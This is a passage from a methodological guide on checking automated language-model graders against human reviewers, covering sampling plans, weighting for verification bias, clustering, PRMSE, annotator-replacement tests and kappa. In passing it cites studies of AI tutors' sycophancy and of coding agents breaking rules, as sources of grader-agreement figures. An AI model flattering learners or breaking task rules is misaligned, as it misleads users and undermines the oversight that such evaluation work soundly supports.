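| Final shortlist, 2025–26 | Yes | Assisted review |
| Choice of experts and interview questions | Yes | Assisted review |

*What each part of the Stanford Impact Labs trial can count as.*

Only the judgements people made before the reports came out can serve as an independent reference. Even these are a weaker reference than they could be, because the team was still developing the tool during the cycle and staff were among the reviewers. Neither the final shortlist nor the funding decisions that followed from it can show how well the AI agrees with people.

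Releasing the reports early was reasonable for the team's other aim of learning whether the reports added anything useful. A funder that wants both kinds of evidence can ask each decision maker to submit a provisional shortlist before opening the reports. The funder can then compare the AI's judgements with shortlists made independently, and use any later changes to gauge the AI's influence.

### Settings to fix and record

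Reviewers and the grader should work from the same material. If reviewers read a budget spreadsheet that the grader never receives, some disagreements will result from that difference in information. They should also use the same rubric. In *Just Ask the Model*, a later Unjournal study by Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues (2026), GPT-5 Pro and the paid experts rated papers on the same seven criteria.

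The grading scale matters too. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six language models score the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. They compared the students' average with the models' average using the intraclass correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement. Unlike ordinary correlation, it also drops when one side scores consistently higher.

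| Scale | Agreement between people and models | Average gap, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

*Results of Li and colleagues across all six sets of items.*

The 0–5 scale gave the highest agreement overall, but not on every task. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, 0–10 was best (0.570, against 0.517 for 0–5). With only 25 items from each set, chance may explain some of these differences. Agreement varied far more by type of task than by scale. On the 0–5 scale, it ranged from 0.517 on MT-Bench to 0.905 on judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

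The foundation should still keep its 1–10 scale, because its reviewers know it and its threshold depends on it. An organisation starting from scratch could try two or three scales on its own cases before the run. But the grader should use the same scale as the reviewers, rather than score from 0 to 100 and have its scores divided by ten. After Li and colleagues converted scores to a common range, the agreement between each model's scores on the three scales averaged 0.96 for moral choices but only 0.74 for MT-Bench.

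To keep the grader fixed, the team has to use a dated model version, because the supplier can point a general model name to a newer model. Such a change can be hard to spot from average scores. In *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-5 graded 276 finance papers, and their average scores, both about 82, were within 0.01 points of each other, but they gave the same score to only 1.8% of the papers. The team also needs to keep the settings and the number of runs per case fixed. If the grader scores each case several times, the plan should state how to combine the scores, so that nobody can pick the most convenient result.

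Besides the score, time, version and exact input, the system should store the grader's full response, so that the analyst can find cases where the software recorded a different score from the one the grader wrote. It should also record failed attempts. In the experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues, about 3.5% of 192,000 attempts produced no usable score. If long or badly scanned cases fail most often, dropping them leaves an easier set and makes the grader look more accurate than it is. The plan should specify whether a failure counts as an error or sends the case to a person.

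Both sets of scores need to be locked before anyone compares them. Each reviewer submits a score before discussing the case with colleagues. Any later correction is added as a new entry with a reason, and the original stays in place. Someone who neither reviewed cases nor built the grader then joins the two sets of scores. Anyone who re-examines the disagreements afterwards should not know which score came from the grader.

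## Choosing which cases people review, and how many

The foundation has a human score for every application because its reviewers read them all anyway. A company that wants to check 10,000 chatbot conversations a month for severe harm cannot afford to have people read them all, so the grader scores every conversation and people review only some. The grader's measured quality then depends heavily on how the company picks the conversations for review.

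A simple random sample contains few of the rare cases that matter most. If 2% of conversations are severe, a random sample of 500 will contain about ten. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, calculates that a team needs roughly 145 cases that people have labelled positive to estimate a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. At a rate of 2%, the team would have to review about 7,250 random conversations to find 145 severe ones.

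### What a review of flagged cases leaves out

Reviewing only the cases the grader flags takes much less work and turns up plenty of severe cases. It also shows how many flags were false alarms, but it can't reveal misses, because those are all among the unflagged cases. Medical researchers call this verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives the example of a blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose result is above a threshold, so they know little about how many men below it have cancer. As *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains, checking only the positive results makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low.

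As with ETS's e-rater check, reviewing only disagreements misses mistakes that both graders make. In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), two language models graded AI tutors for sycophancy, the habit of telling students what they want to hear. The researchers reviewed all 530 cases on which the graders disagreed, plus 100 random cases on which they agreed. Among those 100, the researchers overturned 10 passes that both graders had given. Similar errors probably remain among the agreed cases that nobody reviewed.

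### Weighting the misses

Suppose the grader flags 300 of the 10,000 conversations. People review all 300 and find that 180 are severe. They then review a random sample of 500 from the 9,700 unflagged conversations and find 4 severe ones. The grader caught 180 of the 184 severe conversations they found, an apparent sensitivity of 98%.

That figure is wrong because people reviewed every flagged conversation but only about one in 19 of the others. The correct calculation has four steps:

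1. Each unflagged conversation in the sample represents 9,700 / 500 = 19.4 conversations.
2. The 4 misses therefore represent 4 × 19.4 = 77.6, or about 78 misses in the whole batch.
3. The batch contains about 180 + 78 = 258 severe conversations.
4. The grader's sensitivity is 180 / 258, or about 70%.

Weighting moves specificity the other way, from 81% to 99%.

The estimate of 70% is very uncertain because it is based on only four conversations. Under the Clopper–Pearson interval, finding 4 severe cases in 500 is compatible with a true rate from 0.22% to 2.04%. Among 9,700 conversations, that means between 21 and 198 misses, and a sensitivity between 90% and 48%. In Anglin's simulations, this and similar methods performed better than the usual textbook formula, whose intervals are often too narrow when samples are small or rates are close to 0 or 1.

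One more miss in the sample would have lowered the estimate to 65%, and one fewer would have raised it to 76%. Cronin and Vickers show the same instability in a hypothetical screening study of 500 patients. Finding one miss instead of two among 40 checked patients raised the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%.

Lawyers face this problem when they search millions of documents for the relevant ones. Webber (2012) warns in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* that a small sample of the rejected documents may contain no relevant ones, which makes the search look perfect. People who evaluate their own search therefore have an incentive to keep the sample small. If the company had reviewed only 100 unflagged conversations, it would have had about a 45% chance of finding no misses and reporting a sensitivity of 100%.

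Webber also found that spending 20% of the reviewing on flagged documents and 80% on the rest gave close to the narrowest interval for sensitivity in a range of simulated searches. For the company's 800 reviews, this would mean 160 flagged and 640 unflagged conversations. The drawback is a rougher estimate of how many flags are false alarms.

### When reviewers find no misses

If reviewers find no misses in *n* random cases, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who reported operations without complications. The rule works for samples of more than about 30.

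The rule follows from the probability that *n* independent cases contain no misses, which is (1 − *p*)ⁿ if the true miss rate is *p*. This probability falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. So if reviewers find no misses in 500 cases, the true rate could still be 0.6%. The company could then have 58 misses among the 9,700 unflagged conversations, and a sensitivity as low as 76%.

The same rule can be used to work out how many cases people need to review. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that ruling out a failure rate of 1% requires 299 cases without a failure, ruling out 0.1% requires 2,995, and ruling out 0.01% requires almost 30,000.

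If the company wants to show that the grader's sensitivity is at least 90%, the 180 severe conversations it caught allow for no more than 20 misses among the 9,700 unflagged conversations, a rate of 0.21%. Reviewers would have to read about 1,450 of those 9,700 without finding a severe one. A grader that had missed only 10, for a sensitivity of 95%, would have only about a 20% chance of passing this test. The company should therefore plan a larger sample that allows for a miss or two. With one miss in a sample of *n*, the upper limit is about 4.7/*n*, so a sample of 2,300 could contain one miss and still meet the standard.

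### Adding the cases that matter

Sampling every kind of case at random, and taking extra cases from the groups that matter most, is better than either a purely random sample or a review of only flagged cases. These groups usually include the grader's highest and lowest scores, where a large disagreement tends to do the most harm, and high-stakes cases whatever their score, such as conversations with children. The team needs to know each case's chance of selection, because the case's weight is 1 divided by that chance.

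| Group | Cases | Reviewed | Chance of review | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes, any score | 100 | 100 | 100% | 1 |
| Highest grader scores | 300 | 150 | 50% | 2 |
| Lowest grader scores | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 5 |
| Everything else | 8,600 | 430 | 5% | 20 |

*A possible plan for reviewing 880 of 10,000 conversations. Each conversation belongs to the first group that fits it.*

If reviewers found large disagreements in 10, 30, 20 and 13 conversations from the four groups, the unweighted rate would be 73 / 880, or 8.3%. The weighted total would be 10 + 60 + 100 + 260 = 430, or 4.3% of the whole batch.

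Dividing the unflagged cases by score can also make the estimate of sensitivity more precise. Suppose 60 of the company's 78 misses are among 700 conversations that scored just below the threshold. If the company reviews 160 of those and 340 of the other 9,000, the standard error of the estimated number of misses (the typical size of its chance error) is 25, compared with 38 for a simple random sample of 500 unflagged conversations. A simple random sample would need about 1,040 to be as precise.

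Hospital researchers used weighting of this kind long before language models. *The incidence, root-causes, and outcomes of adverse events in surgical units* describes a Dutch review of 7,926 patient records that deliberately oversampled deaths and patients from university hospitals. The reviewers found 744 adverse events, more than 9 per 100 records. After weighting, the estimated rates were 3.6% of admissions for surgical adverse events and 2.1% for other adverse events.

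*Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) applied the method to a language model that checked whether software had removed clues to race from documents used in charging decisions. Short documents had a 3.8% chance of human review and long ones 0.7%, so each short document in the sample counted for about 26 and each long one for about 140. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) formed the groups from the graders' own results. Three language models voted on whether administrative texts about funding concerned research, and the researchers sampled separately from each pattern of votes. Texts about larger sums had a higher chance of review, and people read every text for the 71 largest research grants and commitments. But 391 texts had no positive amount to sample by, so they could not be selected, and weighting the sample cannot correct for their absence.

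Cases must be drawn at random within each group, and the first rows of a list are rarely a random sample. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), people checked an automated grader on the first rows of each list. In one list, the first 22 rows contained five of the seven true cases, which would happen by chance about one time in 200. The researchers reported this and did not treat the agreement on those rows as representative.

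### Agreement in random and targeted samples

Two audits from 2026 show how much agreement can depend on which cases people check. In *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (Knight, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026), an automated grader marked a model's answers to questions about old conversations, and two people checked 125 of the grades. The researchers picked 100 of the answers at random and the rest deliberately, mostly because their grades could change one of the study's main settings. The two people did not know which answers had been picked at random.

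After the reviewers settled their differences, their verdicts matched the grader's on 92 of 99 random answers (93%), but only 14 of 21 added ones (67%). The first figure estimates agreement across all the answers. The second comes from a small sample, so it is only a rough guide to the grader's reliability where its mistakes would have mattered most. Pooling the two groups without weights gives 88%, which does not describe either group.

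*SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) tested whether language models refuse to help with research misconduct. GPT-5.5 graded the responses, and three people checked about 200 of them for each of five ways of wording the request.

| Wording of the request | Grader agreed with the human majority | All three people agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Most Overt | 87.5% | 79.5% |
| Overt | 93.0% | 92.5% |
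| Covert | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| Most Covert | 96.5% | 94.0% |
| Benign | 99.0% | 98.0% |

*Agreement in the audit by Meguimtsop and colleagues.*

Overall agreement was 90.8%. This average is fair for the benchmark, where each wording made up a fifth of the requests, but live requests would have a different mix. If half of them were like the Covert ones and the rest were split evenly among the other wordings, agreement would be about 86%. The people also disagreed with each other most on Covert requests, so grader error may not explain the whole gap. Few teams would have guessed that Covert requests would be harder to grade than Most Covert ones, so there is good reason to sample every group, not just those that look difficult.

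### Many cases from one source

The sample sizes above assume that each case is separate evidence. Cases from the same author, or answers to the same prompt, often share whatever confuses the grader. In the audit by Knight and colleagues, for example, a single question accounted for five of the disagreements. Statisticians call such a group a cluster, and estimate how many independent cases the sample is worth with this formula:

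effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

Here *n* is the number of cases, *m* is the average number per cluster, and ρ is the intraclass correlation, which measures how similar results are within a cluster. Every case counts in full when ρ is 0, but each cluster counts as a single case when ρ is 1, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) points out.

Suppose the company's 500 unflagged conversations come from 50 users with ten each, and ρ is 0.1. The effective sample size is 500 / 1.9, or about 263. Finding no misses would then be consistent with a miss rate of up to about 1.1%, instead of 0.6%. Kaur warns that using the effective size in such a formula gives only an approximation, and recommends a statistical model of the clusters for the final interval.

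Clustering can be far stronger than this. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of language models on industrial maintenance, generated about 45 questions from each underlying rule. Results for questions from the same rule had a correlation of about 0.9, so the thousands of questions gave only as much information as about 130 independent ones. For a model that got 75% right, accounting for this correlation increased the margin of error from 1.2 percentage points to 7.5.

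The best remedy is to review fewer cases from each source and include more sources. Ten more conversations from the same user may add little information compared with ten from new users. A handful of sources is too few even with a correction, since *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that the usual methods understate uncertainty when there are few clusters. If a group in the sampling plan contains only one source, the sample can't show how much sources in that group differ.

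Clusters also matter when choosing held-out cases. If the grader will score texts by new authors, Anglin advises putting all of each author's texts in either the development set or the test set. Otherwise the team may tune the grader to an author's habits and then test it on the same author.

### Cases that people rejected early

Sometimes the team wants to compare the grader's decisions with later outcomes, but some cases have no outcome because people rejected them. Suppose the foundation wants to know whether the grader picks projects that succeed. Of 50 applications the grader would have passed, the foundation funded 30, and 18 of those projects succeeded. The other 20 never started. The reviewers also liked all 30 funded applications, so those results cannot show whether the grader would have found good projects that the reviewers overlooked.

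Weighting does not solve this, because a rejected application had no chance of producing an outcome. It is also unsafe to assume that rejected projects would have done as well as funded ones with the same grader score, because reviewers may have rejected them for something the grader did not measure, such as the applicant's experience. The standard corrections that Cronin and Vickers examined do not allow for this, because they assume that only the test result influenced who got checked.

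The foundation can at least calculate the worst and best cases, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) does for unchecked answers. The success rate of the grader's choices is 18 / 50, or 36%, if all 20 unfunded projects would have failed, and 38 / 50, or 76%, if all 20 would have succeeded. Unlike a confidence interval, this range would not narrow with more applications if the same share of outcomes stayed missing.

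Later follow-up can fill some of the gap. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for blood clots in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal results. Only 57 had the invasive test that served as the main reference. For the other 74, the researchers relied on whether signs of a clot appeared later. The foundation could similarly find out which rejected projects went ahead with other funding. But using a different standard for the two groups can introduce its own bias, and the projects that found other funding may have been the better ones.

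Funding a small random share of the applications just below the threshold would give more reliable evidence, because each of them would have a known chance of producing an outcome. If that costs too much, the foundation can send a random share of its early rejections to full review. This would give it careful human scores to compare with the grader's, though it would not show whether those projects would have succeeded.

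## Building a human reference when reviewers disagree

Even with a well-chosen sample, the result depends on who reviewed each case, because another reviewer might have scored it differently. Renganathan, Mumtaz and Nagaraj, in *Silicon Reviewers*, put agreement between peer reviewers at a kappa of about 0.17, barely above chance. They add that a quarter of funding decisions would change with different reviewers.

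If every case has only one human score, nobody can tell how noisy those scores are. At least some cases, chosen at random, therefore need two or more reviewers working independently. Averaging their scores also reduces the noise, but it takes many reviewers when agreement is poor. If any two reviewers' scores correlated at only 0.17, the average of about 15 reviewers would be as reliable as a single reviewer from a group whose scores correlated at 0.75.

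### Human agreement as a yardstick

Noisy reviewers make a good grader look worse than it is. Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020), in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, showed this with 10,000 simulated responses whose correct scores they knew. They simulated human raters by adding random errors to those scores. The same grader had a correlation of 0.69 with the average of two raters who agreed poorly, and 0.86 with the average of two who agreed well. Even almost perfect graders had a correlation of only 0.80 with single raters whose correlation with each other was 0.65.

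When reviewers disagree, evaluators usually compare the grader's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. This helps within one set of cases, but Loukina and colleagues found that the gap between the two figures was a poor way to compare graders tested on different raters, because it ranked some almost perfect graders below mediocre ones.

The comparison is also misleading if the grader is compared with an average of several reviewers but each reviewer is compared with only one other. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, analysed ratings of 1,600 machine-written summaries by five crowdworkers and three experts. One crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.49 with another's, but at 0.62 with the average of the other four. A grader as good as a crowdworker would also reach about 0.62 against that average, and a team that compared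 this with 0.49 would wrongly conclude that the grader was better than people. The fair method is to leave one reviewer out, then compare both that reviewer and the grader with the average of the rest.

In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) compared 54 graders with each of three experts separately. The experts' average kappa with each other was 0.801. Four graders agreed with the experts unusually closely, with kappas from 0.804 to 0.813. The researchers caution that such close agreement may mean the graders are more reliable than people, or that they are oversimplifying complex judgements.

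Overall agreement can also hide poor results on easy cases. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond correlation*, found that graders can seem to match or beat human agreement when people's labels are uncertain on many cases, but that they fell well behind as the share of cases on which people agreed rose. The researchers recommend reporting results separately by how much people disagreed. The foundation could report one result for applications its two reviewers scored within a point of each other and another for those they scored further apart.

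The choice of reviewers can matter more than their number. In Narayanan's data, the largest grader's ratings had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers agreed with each other fairly well and their average was reliable, so they were not guessing. But the experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the grader's did. The experts' ratings varied with which system had written the summary, while the crowdworkers' varied mainly with the article being summarised. Narayanan does not say which group was right. Reviewers can agree closely about something other than what the organisation wants to measure, so the reference should come from people qualified to make the real decision.

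### How well the grader predicts the true score

A case's true score is the average it would get from very many qualified reviewers. Nobody can observe that average, but if some cases have two independent human scores, an analyst can estimate how well the grader predicts true scores. ETS researchers use the proportional reduction in mean-squared error (PRMSE), the share of the variation in true scores that the grader predicts. Casabianca and colleagues give the derivation.

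Call the grader's score M, one reviewer's score H and the true score T. The reviewer's score is the true score plus a random error, so the squared gap between grader and reviewer includes the errors of both:

average of (M − H)² = average of (M − T)² + variance of reviewer error

Subtracting the reviewer's part leaves the grader's own error. PRMSE compares this with the error from giving every case the same average score, which equals the variance of the true scores:

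PRMSE = 1 − [average of (M − T)² / variance of T]

A perfect grader gets 1, and a grader no better than the constant score gets 0.

The double-scored cases give the missing quantities. The variance of the true scores is the variance of the reviewers' scores multiplied by the correlation between two reviewers, and the rest of the variance is reviewer error. If the foundation's review scores have a variance of 4 and the correlation is 0.75, the true scores have a variance of 3 and the reviewers' errors a variance of 1. If the average squared gap between the grader and a reviewer is 2.31, subtracting the reviewers' error variance leaves 1.31 for the grader's own error, and its PRMSE is 1 − 1.31 / 3, or about 0.56.

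The same result can be split into parts that show what is wrong with the grader:

PRMSE = r² − d² − (r − s)²

Here *r* is the correlation between the grader's scores and the true scores, *d* is the difference between their averages, measured in standard deviations of the true scores, and *s* is the grader's standard deviation divided by that of the true scores. To find *r*, the analyst divides the grader's correlation with one reviewer by the square root of the correlation between two reviewers. If these correlations are 0.70 and 0.75, *r* is 0.70 / √0.75, or about 0.81.

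| | From correlation (r²) | Lost to offset | Lost to spread | PRMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal spread, offset of 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.56 |
| Same spread as the true scores, offset of 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.53 |
| Ideal spread, no offset | 0.65 | 0 | 0 | 0.65 |

*PRMSE for a grader whose correlation with the true score is 0.81.*

The ideal spread is narrower than that of the true scores, because an imperfect grader makes smaller errors if it keeps its scores closer to the average. The foundation could remove the offset by adding a constant to every score, but no such adjustment would raise PRMSE above 0.65 without a grader that had a higher correlation. A single reviewer's unadjusted score would have a PRMSE of 1 − 1 / 3, or 0.67, so this grader, as measured, is a clearly worse guide to the true score than one reviewer, even though the correlations of 0.70 and 0.75 look close.

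To see how PRMSE relates to test results, Casabianca and colleagues took a question with a PRMSE of 0.986 and deliberately made the grader's scores worse. They suggest a minimum of 0.70 unless other evidence supports the grader, because test results changed noticeably below that level. This minimum is tentative, as it comes from a study of one question. Changes to the scores that produced similar PRMSE values could also affect results quite differently. In the shortest version of the test, stretching the grader's scores lowered PRMSE to 0.68, yet 98.7% of pupils still got the same performance level as with human scoring. When shifting the scores lowered PRMSE to 0.66, only 92.2% did. The analyst should therefore report the components of PRMSE as well as the total.

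The memorandum does not explain why the ETS question had a weighted kappa of 0.86 but a PRMSE of only 0.25. If both figures came from the same cases, and the grader and reviewers had the same average and spread, a kappa of 0.86 would imply a PRMSE of at least 0.72. The figures probably came from different samples. In the memorandum's main data, only 568 of 11,532 pupils had the second human score needed to estimate reviewer error. An analyst who finds such a conflict should recalculate both measures on the same double-scored cases before deciding which to believe.

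### Testing whether the grader could replace a reviewer

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer a yes-or-no test of whether a grader could stand in for a human reviewer:

1. At least three people and the grader score the same random cases, usually 50 to 100.
2. The analyst leaves out one person and measures how close that person and the grader each came to the others' scores on every case.
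3. The analyst counts how often the grader was at least as close as the person, and how often the person was at least as close as the grader. Ties count for both.
4. A statistical test checks whether the grader's share of cases is higher than the person's share minus a margin, ε, which allows for the grader's lower cost.
5. The analyst repeats this for each person and corrects for having run several tests.
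6. The grader passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

Suppose three reviewers give an application 8, 7 and 5, and the grader gives it a 6. With the third reviewer left out, the grader's score is closer to the other two than the third reviewer's is. Suppose also that, over 100 applications, the grader is at least as close as the third reviewer in 58, the third reviewer is at least as close as the grader in 59, and the results are the same when each of the other reviewers is left out instead. The grader passes if ε is 0.2, the value suggested for experts, but fails if it is 0.1, the value for crowdworkers. Calderon and colleagues saw the same sensitivity in real data, where almost every grader passed on almost every dataset when ε was above 0.3 and almost none did when it was below 0.05.

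The test can also pass a grader that nearly always gives the most common score. On one set of summaries, people gave the top mark for factual consistency 89% of the time. A small Mistral model that also gave mostly top marks passed on that criterion, although the correlation between its scores and people's across all the criteria was only 0.12. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare scores more weight, which matters for any grader meant to catch rare severe cases.

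In many live systems, no fixed group of people scores every case. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that needs at least three human scores per case but lets them come from different people each time. A program draws cases at random, with repeats, and picks three human scores for each. It calculates the agreement among them, replaces one of the three with the grader's score and calculates agreement again. The program does this for hundreds of rounds, and the grader passes if the replacement increases disagreement by less than 10% in at least 95% of them. For example, if agreement among people is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40 and must stay below 0.44, so agreement must stay above 0.56.

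About 100 cases were often enough. Across 20 datasets, 18 models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairings with a standard prompt, and in 95 when each model used its best prompt. One image dataset also had known correct answers. On that dataset, 8 of the 9 model-prompt combinations that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

The allowance grows as people disagree more, so a useless grader can pass the test if human agreement is low enough. In simulations with agreement below 0.05, a grader that assigned labels at random passed 62% to 92% of the time. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, which peer review may not reach. The foundation would have to check its own reviewers' agreement and then find a third reviewer for about 100 applications.

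Neither test can detect errors that the reviewers and the grader share, because both tests treat the reviewers' common view as correct. They may also penalise a grader that avoids these errors. In one simulation by Omar and colleagues, graders more accurate than the reviewers always passed if they shared the reviewers' habitual mistakes, but passed only 91% of the time if they did not. PRMSE has the same weakness, because an error that every reviewer makes becomes part of the true score. Finding shared errors requires evidence from outside the group, such as later outcomes or cases with known correct answers.

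### Bringing in a third reviewer

When two reviewers' scores are far apart, a third reviewer can help settle the case, a step called adjudication. The third reviewer should score the case without seeing the earlier scores or knowing that anyone disagreed. Mixing in some undisputed cases helps hide which ones are in dispute. Narayanan notes that the experts who rated the summaries did so twice, and saw each other's first scores before the second round. Their agreement rose from 0.41 to 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement. Some of them may have corrected real mistakes, but their second scores were no longer independent.

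If a case goes to the third reviewer because the grader's score differs from a person's, the grader's measured agreement can only go up. Sending cases based on a gap between two human scores avoids this built-in advantage.

Suppose a reviewer and a grader each label 1,000 cases as pass or fail, and they agree on 900. A third reviewer looks at the other 100 and sides with the grader on 40. If the team changes the human reference on those 40, the grader's agreement rises from 90% to 94%. Settling each disputed case by coin toss would have raised it to about 95%.

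The procedure corrects only the mistakes that count against the grader. Suppose the third reviewer also checks a random 200 of the 900 agreed cases and overturns 10 of them. That 5% rate implies about 45 shared errors among the 900. The grader's labels would then match the third reviewer's on about 895 of the 1,000 cases, or 89.5%. Because the sample is only 200 cases, the uncertainty range is wide, from about 86% to 92%, but all of it is below 94%.

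The team should report agreement both before and after adjudication. If the third reviewer overturns many cases on which the first two agreed, the rubric may be unclear or the third reviewer may be applying a different standard. A fourth opinion on a few of those cases can help distinguish between the two.

### Cases with no single right answer

Adjudication assumes that there is one right answer. But two people may reasonably disagree about whether a joke is offensive, and researchers differ on what a grader should be compared with in such cases.

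One view is that the team should settle on a single answer, because the foundation has to either fund an application or turn it down. Omar and colleagues take this view for most uses of human labels, arguing that training or evaluating a model usually requires one target per case. On this view, the part of the judgement that people share is what matters, and the differences between individuals are noise.

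The other view is that disagreement between reviewers is information. A majority label makes a message that five people voted harmless by 3 to 2 look identical to one voted harmless by 5 to 0. It can also discard the judgements of the people best placed to notice a problem. Calderon and colleagues point out that with hate speech, the one person who spots the offence often belongs to an under-represented group. A rating form can also hide reviewers' uncertainty if it makes them choose one rating when they would accept several. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) found that common validation methods picked a grader that performed 34% worse than the one the researchers chose after allowing for more than one correct rating.

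Testing the grader against each group separately can show whose view it follows. Omar and colleagues did this with safety ratings of a chatbot's conversations from people in 13 overlapping groups defined by age, education, gender and race. Four graders passed against all the raters together, but only one passed in every group, and the other three failed against the Latinx raters. This test needs at least three raters from each group on every case, which few organisations have. The researchers also propose a stricter version for teams that lack group labels, in which a grader fails if it makes the scores much more uniform than the raters' own scores.

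How to combine reviewers' scores in a shadow run depends on why the reviewers disagree. The team can find out by asking some of them to score the same cases again a few weeks later, without seeing their first scores. If they often contradict themselves, much of the disagreement is noise, and averaging is reasonable. If each reviewer repeats their earlier scores but they still differ from each other, the disagreement is about standards or values, and the organisation has to decide whose judgement the grader should follow. Either way, the team should record every individual score, because individual scores cannot be recovered from an average.

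## Measuring agreement

Several statistics measure how closely a grader matches the human reference, and the same run can look excellent on one and poor on another. The written plan therefore has to name both the statistic and the pass mark.

### Percentage agreement and kappa

Percentage agreement is the share of cases where the grader and the reviewers gave the same label or score. For scores on a scale, teams often also report the share of cases where the scores were within one point. Both figures are easy to understand, but an easy match on a common label counts as much as a match on a rare, important one.

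Cohen's kappa adjusts for matches that would happen by chance:

kappa = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement. Pₑ is the agreement expected if the grader and the human each assigned labels at random, but used each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for anything worse. With two equally common labels, Pₑ is 50%, so 80% agreement gives a kappa of 0.60.

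*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared raw agreement with kappa for 21 language models used as graders. On JudgeBench, where one of two answers is objectively better, Llama 3.3 70B agreed with the reference labels 66% of the time. Random guessing would give about 50%, and the model's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.28.

The paper's headline result needs careful interpretation, because 85% agreement on MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers, corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48. With two equally common verdicts, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70, so the correction for chance probably explains only part of the drop. Ties may explain some of the rest, because the percentages exclude comparisons that people called a tie, while the kappas apparently include them.

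Figures in literature reviews can be just as hard to compare. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found a median agreement with experts of 0.83 across 13 studies and a median kappa of 0.78 across 10. The two medians cover different selections of studies, so the small gap between them may be misleading. On one dataset with both figures, agreement was 0.80 and kappa was 0.59.

### When one label is rare

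Suppose people and an automated grader check the same 1,000 chatbot conversations for severe harm. They agree that 10 are severe and 960 are not, so agreement is 97%. Each also labels 15 conversations severe that the other does not. The grader therefore labels only 10 of the 25 conversations that people consider severe as severe, despite the high agreement.

Each side labels 2.5% of the conversations severe, so the agreement expected by chance, Pₑ, is 0.025² + 0.975², or about 0.951, and kappa is 0.38. In another batch with the same 30 disagreements, the two sides agree on 485 severe conversations and 485 harmless ones. Agreement is again 97%, but kappa is 0.94.

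| | Severe cases rare | Severe cases common | Severe cases rare, grader flags nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 97% | 97% | 97.5% |
| Kappa | 0.38 | 0.94 | 0 |
| PABAK | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| AC1 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Severe cases found | 10 of 25 | 485 of 500 | 0 of 25 |

*Agreement statistics for three batches of 1,000 conversations. PABAK and AC1 are alternatives to kappa.*

Statisticians have long disagreed about whether a low kappa despite high agreement is a flaw in the measure or a true warning. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* describes two paradoxes, raised by Feinstein and Cicchetti, in how kappa changes with the balance of the labels. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives an example in which two examiners agreed on 53 of 60 eyes, 52 rated "yes" and one rated "no", and kappa was 0.18. The paper then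 rebalances the agreed ratings to 27 "yes" and 26 "no", which raises kappa to 0.77.

Critics of kappa say it makes no sense for the score to change greatly when raters agree just as often. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* reports the statistician Kilem Gwet's objection that the overall shares of each label are the wrong basis for estimating chance agreement. Gwet's own measure, AC1, estimates it differently. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, AC1 stayed fairly steady while kappa fell noticeably once one label made up more than 60% of cases. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) left out kappa because its validation samples were lopsided by design. It instead reported raw agreement, AC1 and another alternative, prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK).

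These alternatives hide a grader's failure to find rare cases. With two labels, PABAK is twice the observed agreement minus 1, so it adds no information. AC1 is 0.97 for a grader that never flags anything. The low kappa for the eyes was informative too, since the examiners agreed on only one of the eight eyes that either had rated "no".

In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of rule-breaking by coding agents, a grader built on Gemini 3 Flash had a kappa of 0.85 for one kind of violation, but −0.01 and −0.02 for two rare kinds. When positive cases are this rare, a kappa just below zero usually means that the grader and the human reviewers had none in common. If each side flagged 10 of 1,000 cases and never the same one, agreement would be 98% and kappa −0.01. The paper attributes the low values largely to rarity, but that explanation makes it easy to dismiss a warning. Although there are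 too few positive cases to prove that the grader can't find these violations, the results provide no evidence that it can.

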